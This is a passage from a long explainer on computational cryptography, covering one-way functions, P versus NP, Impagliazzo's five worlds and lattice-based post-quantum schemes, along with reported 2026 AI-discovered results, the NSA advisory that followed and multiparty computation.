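The difference shows up even for a good generator G with a 128-bit seed. Suppose an attacker picks some of the million positions in the string and checks whether the number of 1s in them is even. For coin flips, it is even exactly half the time. For the 2^128 outputs of G, the fraction is almost never exactly half, and an averaging argument shows that for some choice of positions it is off by at least about 2^−65. A non-uniform attacker can have that choice built in, and then needs only about a million steps. Getting the same advantage by testing seeds would require trying 2^63 of them. This attacker exists mathematically,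 but nobody knows how to build it for a generator in use, because nobody knows how to find the right positions.

A hash function that compresses 257-bit inputs to 256 bits must map two different inputs to the same output. A non-uniform attacker can have such a pair built in and print it immediately, so no fixed hash function is collision-resistant against non-uniform attackers. Theorists avoid this problem by defining collision resistance for a function drawn at random from a large family.

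Built-in advice also models work that an attacker does once and uses many times. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), Adrian and colleagues spent a week on computations for one 512-bit prime that many servers used for the Diffie–Hellman protocol. They could then break each connection in about a minute. Assuming security against non-uniform attackers covers preparation of any length, but the assumption is stronger and so more likely to be false.

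### One-way functions

D had to recognise the output of G. Anyone who can invert G can do that by trying to recover a seed from the string and checking whether G produces that string from it. A random million-bit string almost never has a seed, so it almost always fails the check. Therefore G can be a good generator only if it is also a one-way function.

Formally, a challenger picks a random x and reveals y = f(x). The attacker wins by finding x or any other input that f maps to y. The function f is one-way if it can be computed in polynomial time and every polynomial-time attacker, including randomized ones, wins with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is the classic candidate.

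Most other computational cryptography needs one-way functions too. In any protocol, some function takes the honest users' secrets and coin tosses and outputs everything Eve sees. This function is efficient, because the users compute it whenever they run the protocol. If one-way functions don't exist, Eve can invert it and find secrets consistent with the traffic in polynomial time. The unbounded Eve found such secrets by search.

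The search attack on key agreement picks at random among all the coin tosses that fit, but an inverter might always return the same atypical ones. Impagliazzo and Luby (1989), in *One-way Functions are Essential for Complexity Based Cryptography*, proved that without one-way functions Eve can also sample almost uniformly from the coin tosses that fit.

*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) collects results showing that one-way functions are both necessary and sufficient for pseudorandom generators, private-key encryption, digital signatures, commitments and coin-flipping between people who distrust each other. Public-key encryption also requires one-way functions, but nobody knows how to build it from an arbitrary one.

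### Why P ≠ NP is necessary

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Finding a seed for a given string belongs to NP because Eve can check a proposed seed by running G. If P = NP, she can quickly determine whether any seed beginning with 0 produces the string. She sets the first bit accordingly, then repeats the test for the second, and after 128 tests she has the whole seed. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Kabanets and Andrews, 2011) gives the general form of this argument, which shows how to invert any efficiently computable function.

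One-way functions exist only if P ≠ NP. A proof that some pseudorandom generator is secure against all polynomial-time attackers would also settle whether P = NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. Cryptographers therefore assume hardness instead of proving it.

The reverse implication is not known to hold, because P ≠ NP concerns only the worst case. Diffie and Hellman already saw this difficulty in the knapsack problem, in which the solver gets a list of weights and a total, and must find which weights add up to it. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. But some cases are easy. If the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, a total of 22 must be 16 + 4 + 2. In 1978 Merkle and Hellman published a public-key system that disguised an easy list of weights as a hard one. Shamir broke the basic version in 1982. His algorithm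 only had to be fast for the kind of knapsack that the system generated, not for all knapsacks.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, sorted the possibilities into five worlds:

| World | What is true there | What Alice can do against a bounded Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly | Only what she could do against an unbounded one |
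| Heuristica | NP has hard cases, but finding them is also hard | Practically the same |
| Pessiland | Hard cases are easy to generate, but not with their solutions | Practically the same |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, public-key encryption does not | Encrypt with a short shared key, sign, commit |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Also agree on a secret with a stranger |

He illustrated them with a teacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by setting a problem that Gauss can't solve and then showing the class the solution. Grouse fails in Algorithmica, because Gauss can solve any problem whose solution Grouse can check. In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that keeps Gauss busy for a day. In Pessiland, Grouse can stump Gauss at once but can't solve the problem himself. In Minicrypt, he succeeds by picking x, writing f(x)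 on the board and asking Gauss for an input that produces it.

Alice is in Grouse's position. For each message, she needs new problems that she can solve and Eve cannot. Heuristica doesn't help her because attackers will always put more effort into a break than users put into routine encryption. Pessiland doesn't help because a problem that nobody can solve gives Alice no advantage over Eve. A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out Algorithmica in its strict form, but it would not rule out Heuristica or Pessiland, where the stretched pad is breakable for every choice of G.

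### Hard to compress

The usual candidates for one-way functions come from factoring and a few other problems in number theory and geometry. If one candidate is broken, another may still be secure. Liu and Pass found a single natural problem, from data compression, that is hard exactly when one-way functions exist.

The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x and t is a fixed polynomial. A very short program can print a million zeros. A short program can also print G(s), the million-bit output of a pseudorandom generator G, because it only needs to contain the 128-bit seed s and the code of G. A string of coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. So an algorithm that computed K^t correctly for every string could distinguish the output of any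 pseudorandom generator from random strings. Researchers have known this since the early 2000s.

Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average. K^t is mildly hard on average if, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm computes K^t incorrectly on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, for all sufficiently large n.

One direction of the proof constructs a function that would be hard to invert. Its input is a number ℓ and a block of random bits. It runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t(n) steps, then outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Someone who could invert this function could compute K^t(z) by using the inverter to search for a program of length 1 that prints z, then one of length 2, and so on until the inverter succeeds.

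An inverter that rarely fails on the function's outputs also rarely fails on uniformly random strings, even though the outputs are distributed differently. Every n-bit string has a program of at most n + c bits, for some constant c. A random input to the function specifies that program's length with probability about 1/n and, given that length, the program itself with probability at least 2^−(n+c). The function therefore outputs each string at least 1/n times as often as uniform sampling would, up to a constant factor. This gives only a weakly one-way function, which a theorem from Yao's 1982 paper turns into a strongly one-way function.

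The other direction must account for the possibility that an algorithm is right about nearly all strings but wrong about every output of G, since those outputs are a tiny fraction of all million-bit strings. Liu and Pass use a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and loses almost none of the seed's randomness. It has so many outputs that an algorithm with few errors overall must be right about many of them, and the algorithm can use their low complexity to recognise them.

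Fewer than one n-bit string in 1,024 can be output by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string, so an algorithm that always answers "about n" is almost always close. Liu and Pass show that an efficient algorithm that does even slightly better than this guess can be used to break every one-way function.

Later work tries to connect this with worst-case hardness. According to *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024), Hirahara proved that if NP is hard in the worst case, one-way functions exist exactly when a variant of Kolmogorov complexity is NP-hard to approximate under randomised reductions. A proof of this NP-hardness would rule out both Heuristica and Pessiland. Alice would then need to assume little more than a version of P ≠ NP that covers randomised algorithms.

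### P versus NP in December 2026

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described P versus NP as still open on 3 December 2026. Ten days earlier, Anthropic and then OpenAI had released computer-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. Both proofs show that circuits built from additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries like the determinant but without the minus signs.

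Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this does not settle the original question because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, which can manipulate individual bits. For instance, a computer can try random inputs to test quickly whether an algebraic circuit always gives zero, but the corresponding question for circuits of AND and OR gates is NP-complete.

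Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% when AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture, and rose to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. Since the existence of one-way functions implies P ≠ NP, anyone who shares his estimate should put the probability that they exist at 96% or lower.

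Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP, but they disagree on when a proof will come. Aaronson wrote on 25 November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". OpenAI had just proved that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer, and he had never expected a lower bound of that kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine" (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including neural networks with any possible weights, and he sees no good way to do that.

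A reader replied under the post that the Kepler conjecture must once have looked just as hopeless, because it required ruling out every possible way of stacking spheres, but mathematicians proved it. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow conceded that in 2022 he had failed to imagine AI models finding proofs themselves within five years. He still thinks P versus NP needs techniques that AI models won't come up with on their own.

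Razborov and Rudich found a technical reason for caution in the 1990s. Many proofs that small circuits cannot compute some function work by identifying a property that random functions have and easily computed functions lack. If an efficient algorithm can recognise the property, it can also tell pseudorandom functions from random ones. So if sufficiently strong pseudorandom generators exist, as cryptographers hope, no proof of this type can establish P ≠ NP. Aaronson thinks the VP ≠ VNP proofs avoid this obstacle because they end with a diagonalisation, an older method that constructs an object to differ from every candidate in turn. His optimism therefore has a technical basis, though nobody has yet extended the method to ordinary circuits.

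A proof might change little for Alice in practice, whenever it comes. Proving P ≠ NP would not establish that one-way functions exist, and even a proof that they exist might not show whether G is secure with a 128-bit seed. A proof that P = NP could also have little practical effect because, as Fortnow points out, the algorithm might be too slow for anyone to use.

### More hardware or better algorithms

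An attacker can try to beat a computational guarantee by running more trials or by finding a method that needs fewer. Physics limits the number of trials. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT·ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of deep space, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−23 joules. A counter that erases one bit per step would need about 3 × 10^54 joules to reach 2^256, about 30 billion times the energy the Sun will radiate in its lifetime.

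The same calculation gives much less assurance for a 128-bit seed. Counting to 2^128 at 3 K takes about 10^16 joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in four months. At room temperature it takes a hundred times as much, or about 31 years of output. The search is still out of reach, but because of engineering and money rather than a law of nature. Testing a seed takes far more energy than adding one to a counter, and real chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum.

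The energy argument is incomplete even for 256 bits, because Landauer's limit applies to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, if it uses extra steps and memory. Such a machine would have no minimum energy per step. But a billion machines that each tested a billion billion keys per second would still take about 4 × 10^42 years to try all 2^256 keys.

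Quantum computers can search for a key in fewer steps. Grover's algorithm (1996) searches N candidates in about √N steps, so a 128-bit key takes roughly 2^64 steps and a 256-bit key 2^128. The steps must run one after another, which makes the algorithm hard to speed up with more machines. At a billion steps per second, one quantum computer would take 585 years to run 2^64 steps. A million of them dividing the keys would finish only a thousand times sooner, after about seven months. Doubling the key length cancels Grover's gain, and other researchers proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if it can only test candidates.

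All these limits depend on that condition, and they don't apply to a better algorithm that does not test candidates one by one. Take a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two primes of equal length, as in the RSA public-key system. Finding a factor by trial division takes up to about 2^1024 divisions, far more than the Sun could power. The US standards agency estimates that the number field sieve, which mathematicians developed around 1990, needs about 2^112 steps. Shor's quantum algorithm of 1994 needs a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the number being factored.

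## How have hardness assumptions fared against AI systems that do mathematics?

Researchers broke hardness assumptions long before AI systems did research mathematics. According to *The Mathematical Foundation of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Zong, 2025), the quantum algorithms Peter Shor published in 1994 break both RSA and ElGamal, a scheme built on the same problem as the Diffie–Hellman protocol. They also break elliptic-curve cryptography, a variant of Diffie–Hellman that uses points on a curve and protects much of the internet's traffic. Running them on real keys would take a far larger quantum computer than anyone has built, so cryptographers have had decades to prepare. In 2022 NIST, the US standards agency, chose four "post-quantum" schemes, meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Three of them rely on the hardness of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of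 points in many dimensions.

SIKE, another candidate, was broken with much less warning. NIST kept it for further study in July 2022, eleven years after researchers proposed the design behind it. Less than a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022). Their attack recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. It relied on extra information that SIKE's public keys included because honest users needed it, and did not affect the plainer mathematical problem without that information.

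People found both of those attacks. In 2026 AI systems began to find new ones.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. The best algorithms known before October 2026 didn't try every setting, but they still took about 1.31^n steps.

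In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Refuting ETH requires an algorithm that runs in 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) stands for any quantity that grows more slowly than n. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps would refute ETH but leave P versus NP open, because it would still be slower than any polynomial-time algorithm.

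OpenAI announced on 26 October that one of its models had proved the hypothesis false, and Moon (2026) reported the announcement the next day in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), on 27 October. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens (word fragments). Both companies' algorithms also solve the harder problem of counting how many settings satisfy all the rules, and both companies checked their results with the proof assistant Lean.

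People took longer to understand the proof than Lean took to check it. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, to lead the outside review, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. According to a China Science Daily report, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), OpenAI neither paid the reviewers nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo found the first version impossible to read, so OpenAI's team prepared a clearer one before the release. The team still plans a working group to produce a proof that people can follow in full.

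Theorists had derived many other results from ETH and from a stronger version of it. For example, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved in 2015 that if the stronger version holds, no algorithm can compute the edit distance between two long strings much faster than the textbook method, which compares every position in one string with every position in the other. Their theorem is still correct, but the stronger version is now known to be false, so the theorem no longer gives any reason to think a faster method is impossible.

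The new algorithm does not help solve 3-SAT problems in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used OpenAI's parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every setting of the variables. The version in the main text requires at least 2^(10^10) variables. A faster version in an appendix is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

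Even a much more practical refutation might not help Eve find the seed of Alice's stretched pad. To state her search as a 3-SAT problem, she needs a variable for each bit of the seed and roughly one for each logic gate in the circuit that computes G. If the circuit has 30,000 gates, an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps needs about 2^173 steps, while trying every 128-bit seed takes 2^128. The refutation still matters in theory, because it implies that inverting a one-way function takes at most 2^o(λ) steps if its circuit size grows only in proportion to the key length λ. Cryptographers can therefore no longer assume that such functions are exponentially hard to invert.

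### Why post-quantum schemes use structured lattices

The lattice schemes that NIST chose for encryption and for its main signature standard rest on a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. In a toy version, Bob picks two secret numbers, s1 = 12 and s2 = 35, and publishes two equations modulo 101:

7·s1 + 20·s2 ≈ 78
50·s1 + 3·s2 ≈ 98

The exact right-hand sides are 77 and 99, and Bob has shifted each by one. If he had published the exact values, Eve could solve the equations with school algebra. In this small example, she can still succeed by trying every combination of small errors. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of NIST's encryption standard, has 512 unknowns modulo 3,329. That leaves far too many combinations to try, and the errors grow as she combines equations to eliminate unknowns.

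In an unstructured scheme, all the coefficients are independent random numbers, so 512 equations in 512 unknowns need 262,144 of them. Structured schemes save work by dividing the table of coefficients into square blocks and generating each block from a single row. Each new row shifts the previous one a place to the right and moves the last number to the front with its sign changed, so 3, 1, 4, 2 is followed by −2, 3, 1, 4. The length of a block's rows is called the degree, and the number of blocks along each side of the table is called the rank. ML-KEM always uses degree 256, with rank 2, 3 or 4 depending on the security level. At rank 2, it needs 1,024 random numbers instead of 262,144.

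The structure makes computation faster and keys and signatures shorter. An ML-KEM-512 public key takes 800 bytes, while one for FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme, takes 9,616 bytes at the same security level. HAWK, a proposed signature scheme on which Anthropic had reported a finding before November, also uses a structured lattice. Its signatures can be as short as 555 bytes, while those of ML-DSA, NIST's main lattice signature standard, take at least 2,420 bytes.

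Designers knew that an attacker might be able to exploit the regularity of structured lattices. But Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks essentially ignore this structure. Cryptographers therefore estimated the security of structured lattices as if they were unstructured ones of the same size.

### Anthropic's attack on structured lattices

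On 30 November Anthropic published quantum algorithms, found with AI, that do exploit the structure. Daniel Simon had earlier made a stronger claim, announcing a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems. By 15 August Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that the algorithm itself could not work, so fixing Simon's analysis would not help. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes both papers.

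Anthropic had shown its results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November. Their assessment, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), appeared on the day of the release. CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group. It describes the main attack as quasi-polynomial, which means that for a fixed rank the number of steps grows like n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the degree. Such a function grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential:

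| Degree n | n^(log2 n) | 2^n |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 512 | 2^81 | 2^512 |
| 1,024 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
| 65,536 | 2^256 | 2^65,536 |

These figures show only how the two functions grow. The running time of Anthropic's attack also depends on a multiplier in the exponent, which the term "quasi-polynomial" does not specify. For example, a multiplier of 16 would turn the 2^64 in the first row into 2^1,024.

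The actual amount of computation required is higher still. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimated that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks on the same schemes are already wildly impractical but need vastly less computation, so the new algorithm is worse than those attacks for anyone trying to read Alice's messages today.

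Anthropic's speed-up matters because it affects how much security longer keys would add. If designers strengthened ML-KEM by raising the degree, its security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than they had believed. The standards instead raise the rank and keep the degree at 256. The computing resources the attack needs rise steeply with rank, so the speed-up does not apply to how these schemes are actually scaled. CIRG nevertheless expects improvements in the near future and advises users to choose the highest security level each application can support.

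The importance of rank was not clear at first. Before the paper came out, Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the two main structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. After seeing the paper, he added that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, and concluded that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part of the running time. Tsai (2026) quotes this update in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

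Aaronson's first post relied on the paper's title, which had leaked through a failed commitment. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had been told of the result, posted a cryptographic hash of the title so he could later prove he had known it. A hash function is hard to invert on random inputs, but a paper title is far from random, and Hoskinson had evidently not added secret random bits. Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to generate plausible titles until one matched the hash. The same kind of guessing defeats public-key encryption that uses no randomness.

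Other results in Anthropic's collection were good news for cryptographers. The company reported no faster attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no faster quantum attack on unstructured ones. Some of its theorems also strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG counts these results as meaningful evidence that unstructured schemes can resist quantum computers. But a failed search is stronger evidence when it is more thorough, so CIRG also asks AI companies to disclose which attacks they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

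Attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers have made some progress by another method. CIRG mentions recent attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of ETH and run in slightly less than exponential time. If these attacks call OpenAI's algorithm in its published form, Szeider's calculation applies to them too, and the algorithm gives them no advantage on any input that a computer could store.

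### The weaknesses that nobody has described

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the NSA's text and the first reactions. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, called on organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. UK officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat.

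The NSA and two other US bodies gave a similar reassurance in a separate statement the same day. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the mixed messages confused even security experts, and cryptocurrency prices plunged.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a little more detail in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so patching software would not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods.

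On Wednesday the NSA told operators to move quickly to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two days after Anthropic had lowered its long-term confidence in both standards. These positions are compatible because the attack on the standards needs a quantum computer and more than 2^1000 operations, whereas the older systems have newly discovered weaknesses and Shor's algorithm would also break them.

The published results are a biased sample of what AI systems have found. Anthropic and OpenAI released the lattice attack and the refutations of ETH, which endanger no deployed system, and withheld the findings that might endanger one. Someone who read only the published papers would conclude that AI cryptanalysis produces nothing but attacks too slow to use.

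### Are 256-bit elliptic curves broken?

None of the public statements names the affected systems. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes from the wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. These include P-256 and Curve25519, which secure most connections that do not yet use post-quantum cryptography.

Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, relies mainly on a list of algorithms that the NSA wants operators to look for in their systems. The list includes a family of signatures usually based on Curve25519 and every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521. It omits RSA, and the advisory accepts RSA and P-384 as stopgaps. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would pose little threat without large enough quantum computers, and the agencies reported no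 advance in building them.

Ryan Hurst, who has worked on migrations of this kind, finds the list less revealing. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he points out that both stopgaps, P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, come from earlier NSA guidance, so he would expect to see them in the new advisory whether or not anyone had found an attack. He suspects a simpler motive, which is that AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how long it takes to change its own systems.

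Hurst's objection weakens the evidence from the list, since only a change from the earlier guidance could point to a new discovery. Valsorda does identify one such change. The NSA had long opposed hybrid key exchange, which combines an old method with a new one, but now allows a widely available hybrid of Curve25519 and ML-KEM. That shows urgency, but not which algorithm is weak. The statement of 5 December, which came after both men had written, confirms that the companies found real mathematical weaknesses, so Hurst's simpler explanation is incomplete. However, the statement doesn't mention elliptic curves.

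Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, had received a briefing and, in a post that Tsai quotes, told readers to assume that the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. His description is broader than Valsorda's reading, and may either describe the discovery or just repeat the standard list of systems that need replacing because of Shor's algorithm.

If Valsorda is right, a larger curve could still delay a successful attack. On an ordinary computer, the best publicly known attack takes about 2^128 steps against a well-chosen 256-bit curve and about 2^192 against a 384-bit one. If a new method cut both exponents by a third, breaking the smaller curve would take about 2^85 steps, which a rich attacker might be able to afford, while breaking the larger one would still take 2^128. But Valsorda warns that attacks tend to improve, and a quantum computer large enough for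 Shor's algorithm would break both curves.

### Could cryptographers do without the structure?

Aaronson had doubted the choice of structured lattices for years. When NIST made its selection in 2022, he asked people why they would "dance on the ledge" rather than accept larger keys, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. He sees Anthropic's result as support for his fears, but he doesn't consider it an imminent danger, because the attack needs a quantum computer, its constants are huge, and most current users combine the lattice schemes with older ones.

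His argument is strongest for systems that can handle longer keys. A diplomatic archive that must stay secret for decades could easily use keys of 9,616 bytes instead of 800, and the unstructured scheme removes a risk that has now partly materialised. But many devices and protocols cannot easily handle the larger keys, and a slower transition would leave them using cryptography that Shor's algorithm breaks with far less computation than the lattice attack requires. CIRG therefore recommends continuing the move to the current standards while NIST standardises more alternatives, even if these are less efficient.

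Public-key encryption always needs some structure, because a mathematical relation must allow Bob's private key to undo what anyone can do with his public key. Eve can try to exploit that relation. Shor's algorithm uses the repeating pattern in the powers of a number. The attack on SIKE used information that made the two honest users' calculations agree. Learning with errors has such a relation even without the repeated rows, so unstructured schemes still give Eve something to exploit, though less.

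Signatures need only one-way functions, so designers can build them from hash functions that scramble their input with as little regularity as possible. SPHINCS+, the only scheme in NIST's 2022 selection that does not use lattices, works this way. Its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long, more than three times the length of the shortest in ML-DSA. Public-key encryption has no comparable fallback, so a broad failure of algebraic assumptions would hurt it more.

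Shafi Goldwasser, who introduced semantic security with Micali, draws a more optimistic lesson from the same events. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that people come to trust cryptography when it survives attempts to break it, and that AI lets researchers make better attempts. She favours careful disclosure of dangerous findings but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies.

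The events of 2026 support her last point. OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted ETH in the same month, and each separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography. If two companies can reach such results without sharing their work, a third group may well do the same, so secrecy can give defenders a head start, but they should not count on a long one.

Goldwasser also has a commercial interest, which the article discloses. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on data without decrypting it. The usual homomorphic schemes rely on structured lattices of rank 1, often with degrees in the tens of thousands. Anthropic's attack works better at low rank and high degree. CIRG's published estimate of the computing resources the attack needs covers the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so homomorphic schemes need a separate estimate.

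### Replacing a scheme before it fails

Officials and companies have set different dates for leaving the old public-key schemes. Otto (2026) gives the dates for national security purchases and for Google in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The federal dates come from a June order, which the White House summarises in *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Hurst cites the British timetable.

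| Who | What must move | By |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own encryption | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | High-value assets, for certain uses | 2030 or 2031 |
| UK organisations with critical systems or high-value data | The most important work | 1 January 2031 |

Anthropic and OpenAI know what the weaknesses are, and they brought their own deadline forward from "several years out". The earlier deadline is perhaps the best public clue to how seriously they take the weaknesses, although software companies can also move faster than governments.

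Deadlines of this kind often slip. Hurst recalls that US agencies had until December 2009 to sign their internet domain records cryptographically, with guidance and a pilot project to help them. Nearly seventeen years later, public scans still find unsigned federal domains. Some devices check their software updates with an algorithm fixed in the hardware, and their owners may have to replace the circuit board to change it.

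Installing the new algorithm does not protect a system that still trusts keys for the old one. Suppose Bob's computer accepts software updates signed under either an old elliptic-curve key or a new ML-DSA key. If Eve learns to forge the old signatures, she can send him malicious updates that his computer will accept until it stops trusting the old key. Website certificates have the same problem on a much larger scale, because every browser and device that still trusts an old root key remains exposed.

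Hybrids offer some protection while the replacement goes on. For a simple version, Alice could stretch two independent seeds with two unrelated generators, G1 and G2, and encrypt her message m as

c = m ⊕ G1(s1) ⊕ G2(s2)

If either generator's output is indistinguishable from coin flips, so is the combined pad, and Eve learns nothing useful even if she can break the other generator completely. Hybrids such as the one the NSA now allows apply the same idea to key agreement by deriving a single key from a Curve25519 secret and an ML-KEM secret, so Eve needs both secrets to get the key.

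If one scheme in a hybrid is broken, the hybrid is only as strong as the other. A quantum computer that can run Shor's algorithm could break Curve25519, so combining it with ML-KEM would be no stronger against that computer than ML-KEM alone. For long-term secrets, following CIRG's advice to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations therefore requires two post-quantum schemes that do not both use structured lattices.

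In a 2019 experiment, Google and Cloudflare protected some Chrome connections with a hybrid of Curve25519 and SIKE. When SIKE was broken in 2022, Curve25519 still kept those connections secret. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, Curve25519 may eventually fail too, letting anyone who recorded the traffic read it without a quantum computer.

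## How many participants must be honest when no problem is assumed to be hard?

Shamir's secret sharing needs no hardness assumption, so a faster algorithm cannot weaken it. In 1988 two groups of researchers proved that people who hold shares can also compute with them. The three hospitals can therefore learn their total number of patients, or any other function of their records, without showing each other the records or assuming that any problem is hard, but they have to trust that enough of them are honest.

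In secure multiparty computation, n participants compute an agreed function of their private inputs while an adversary controls at most t of them. *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) proved that every function has a perfectly secure protocol if t < n/2 and the corrupted participants are semi-honest, or if t < n/3 and they are malicious. *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols* (Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård, 1988) reached almost the same results at the same time by a different method, which leaves a tiny probability of error. Both results require that each pair of participants can communicate privately.

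### Imitating a trusted helper

A designer might start by listing what such a protocol must guarantee, such as secret inputs and a correct result. Cramer, Damgård and Nielsen (2009), in *Multiparty Computation, an Introduction*, explain why such a list can easily be incomplete. In a sealed-bid auction, a dishonest bidder might alter a rival's encrypted bid to make it one euro higher, then submit the result as his own. Both guarantees still hold, because he never learns the rival's bid and the protocol picks the right winner from the bids it receives.

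The standard definition avoids the list by comparing the protocol with an imaginary helper who cannot be corrupted. The helper collects everyone's input in private, computes the function and gives each participant the output. A protocol is secure if the corrupted participants could have produced everything they see in it from their own inputs and outputs alone. The definition therefore allows them to learn anything they can work out from those inputs and outputs. For example, two of the three hospitals can pool their counts and subtract them from the total to learn the third hospital's count, and no protocol for computing the total can prevent that.

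### Multiplying numbers that nobody can see

Suppose hospital 1 holds the number 3, hospital 2 holds 4, and at most one of the three hospitals is corrupted. They calculate modulo 11. Hospital 1 uses the line 3 + 2x to share its number, and hospital 2 uses 4 + 5x. Hospital 1 receives the value of each line at x = 1, hospital 2 the value at x = 2, and hospital 3 the value at x = 3.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
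|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Share of 4 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Sum of the two shares | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Product of the two shares | 1 | 10 | 6 |

Addition needs no communication. Each hospital adds its own two shares, and the results, 3, 10 and 6, lie on the line 7 + 7x, so they are shares of 7.

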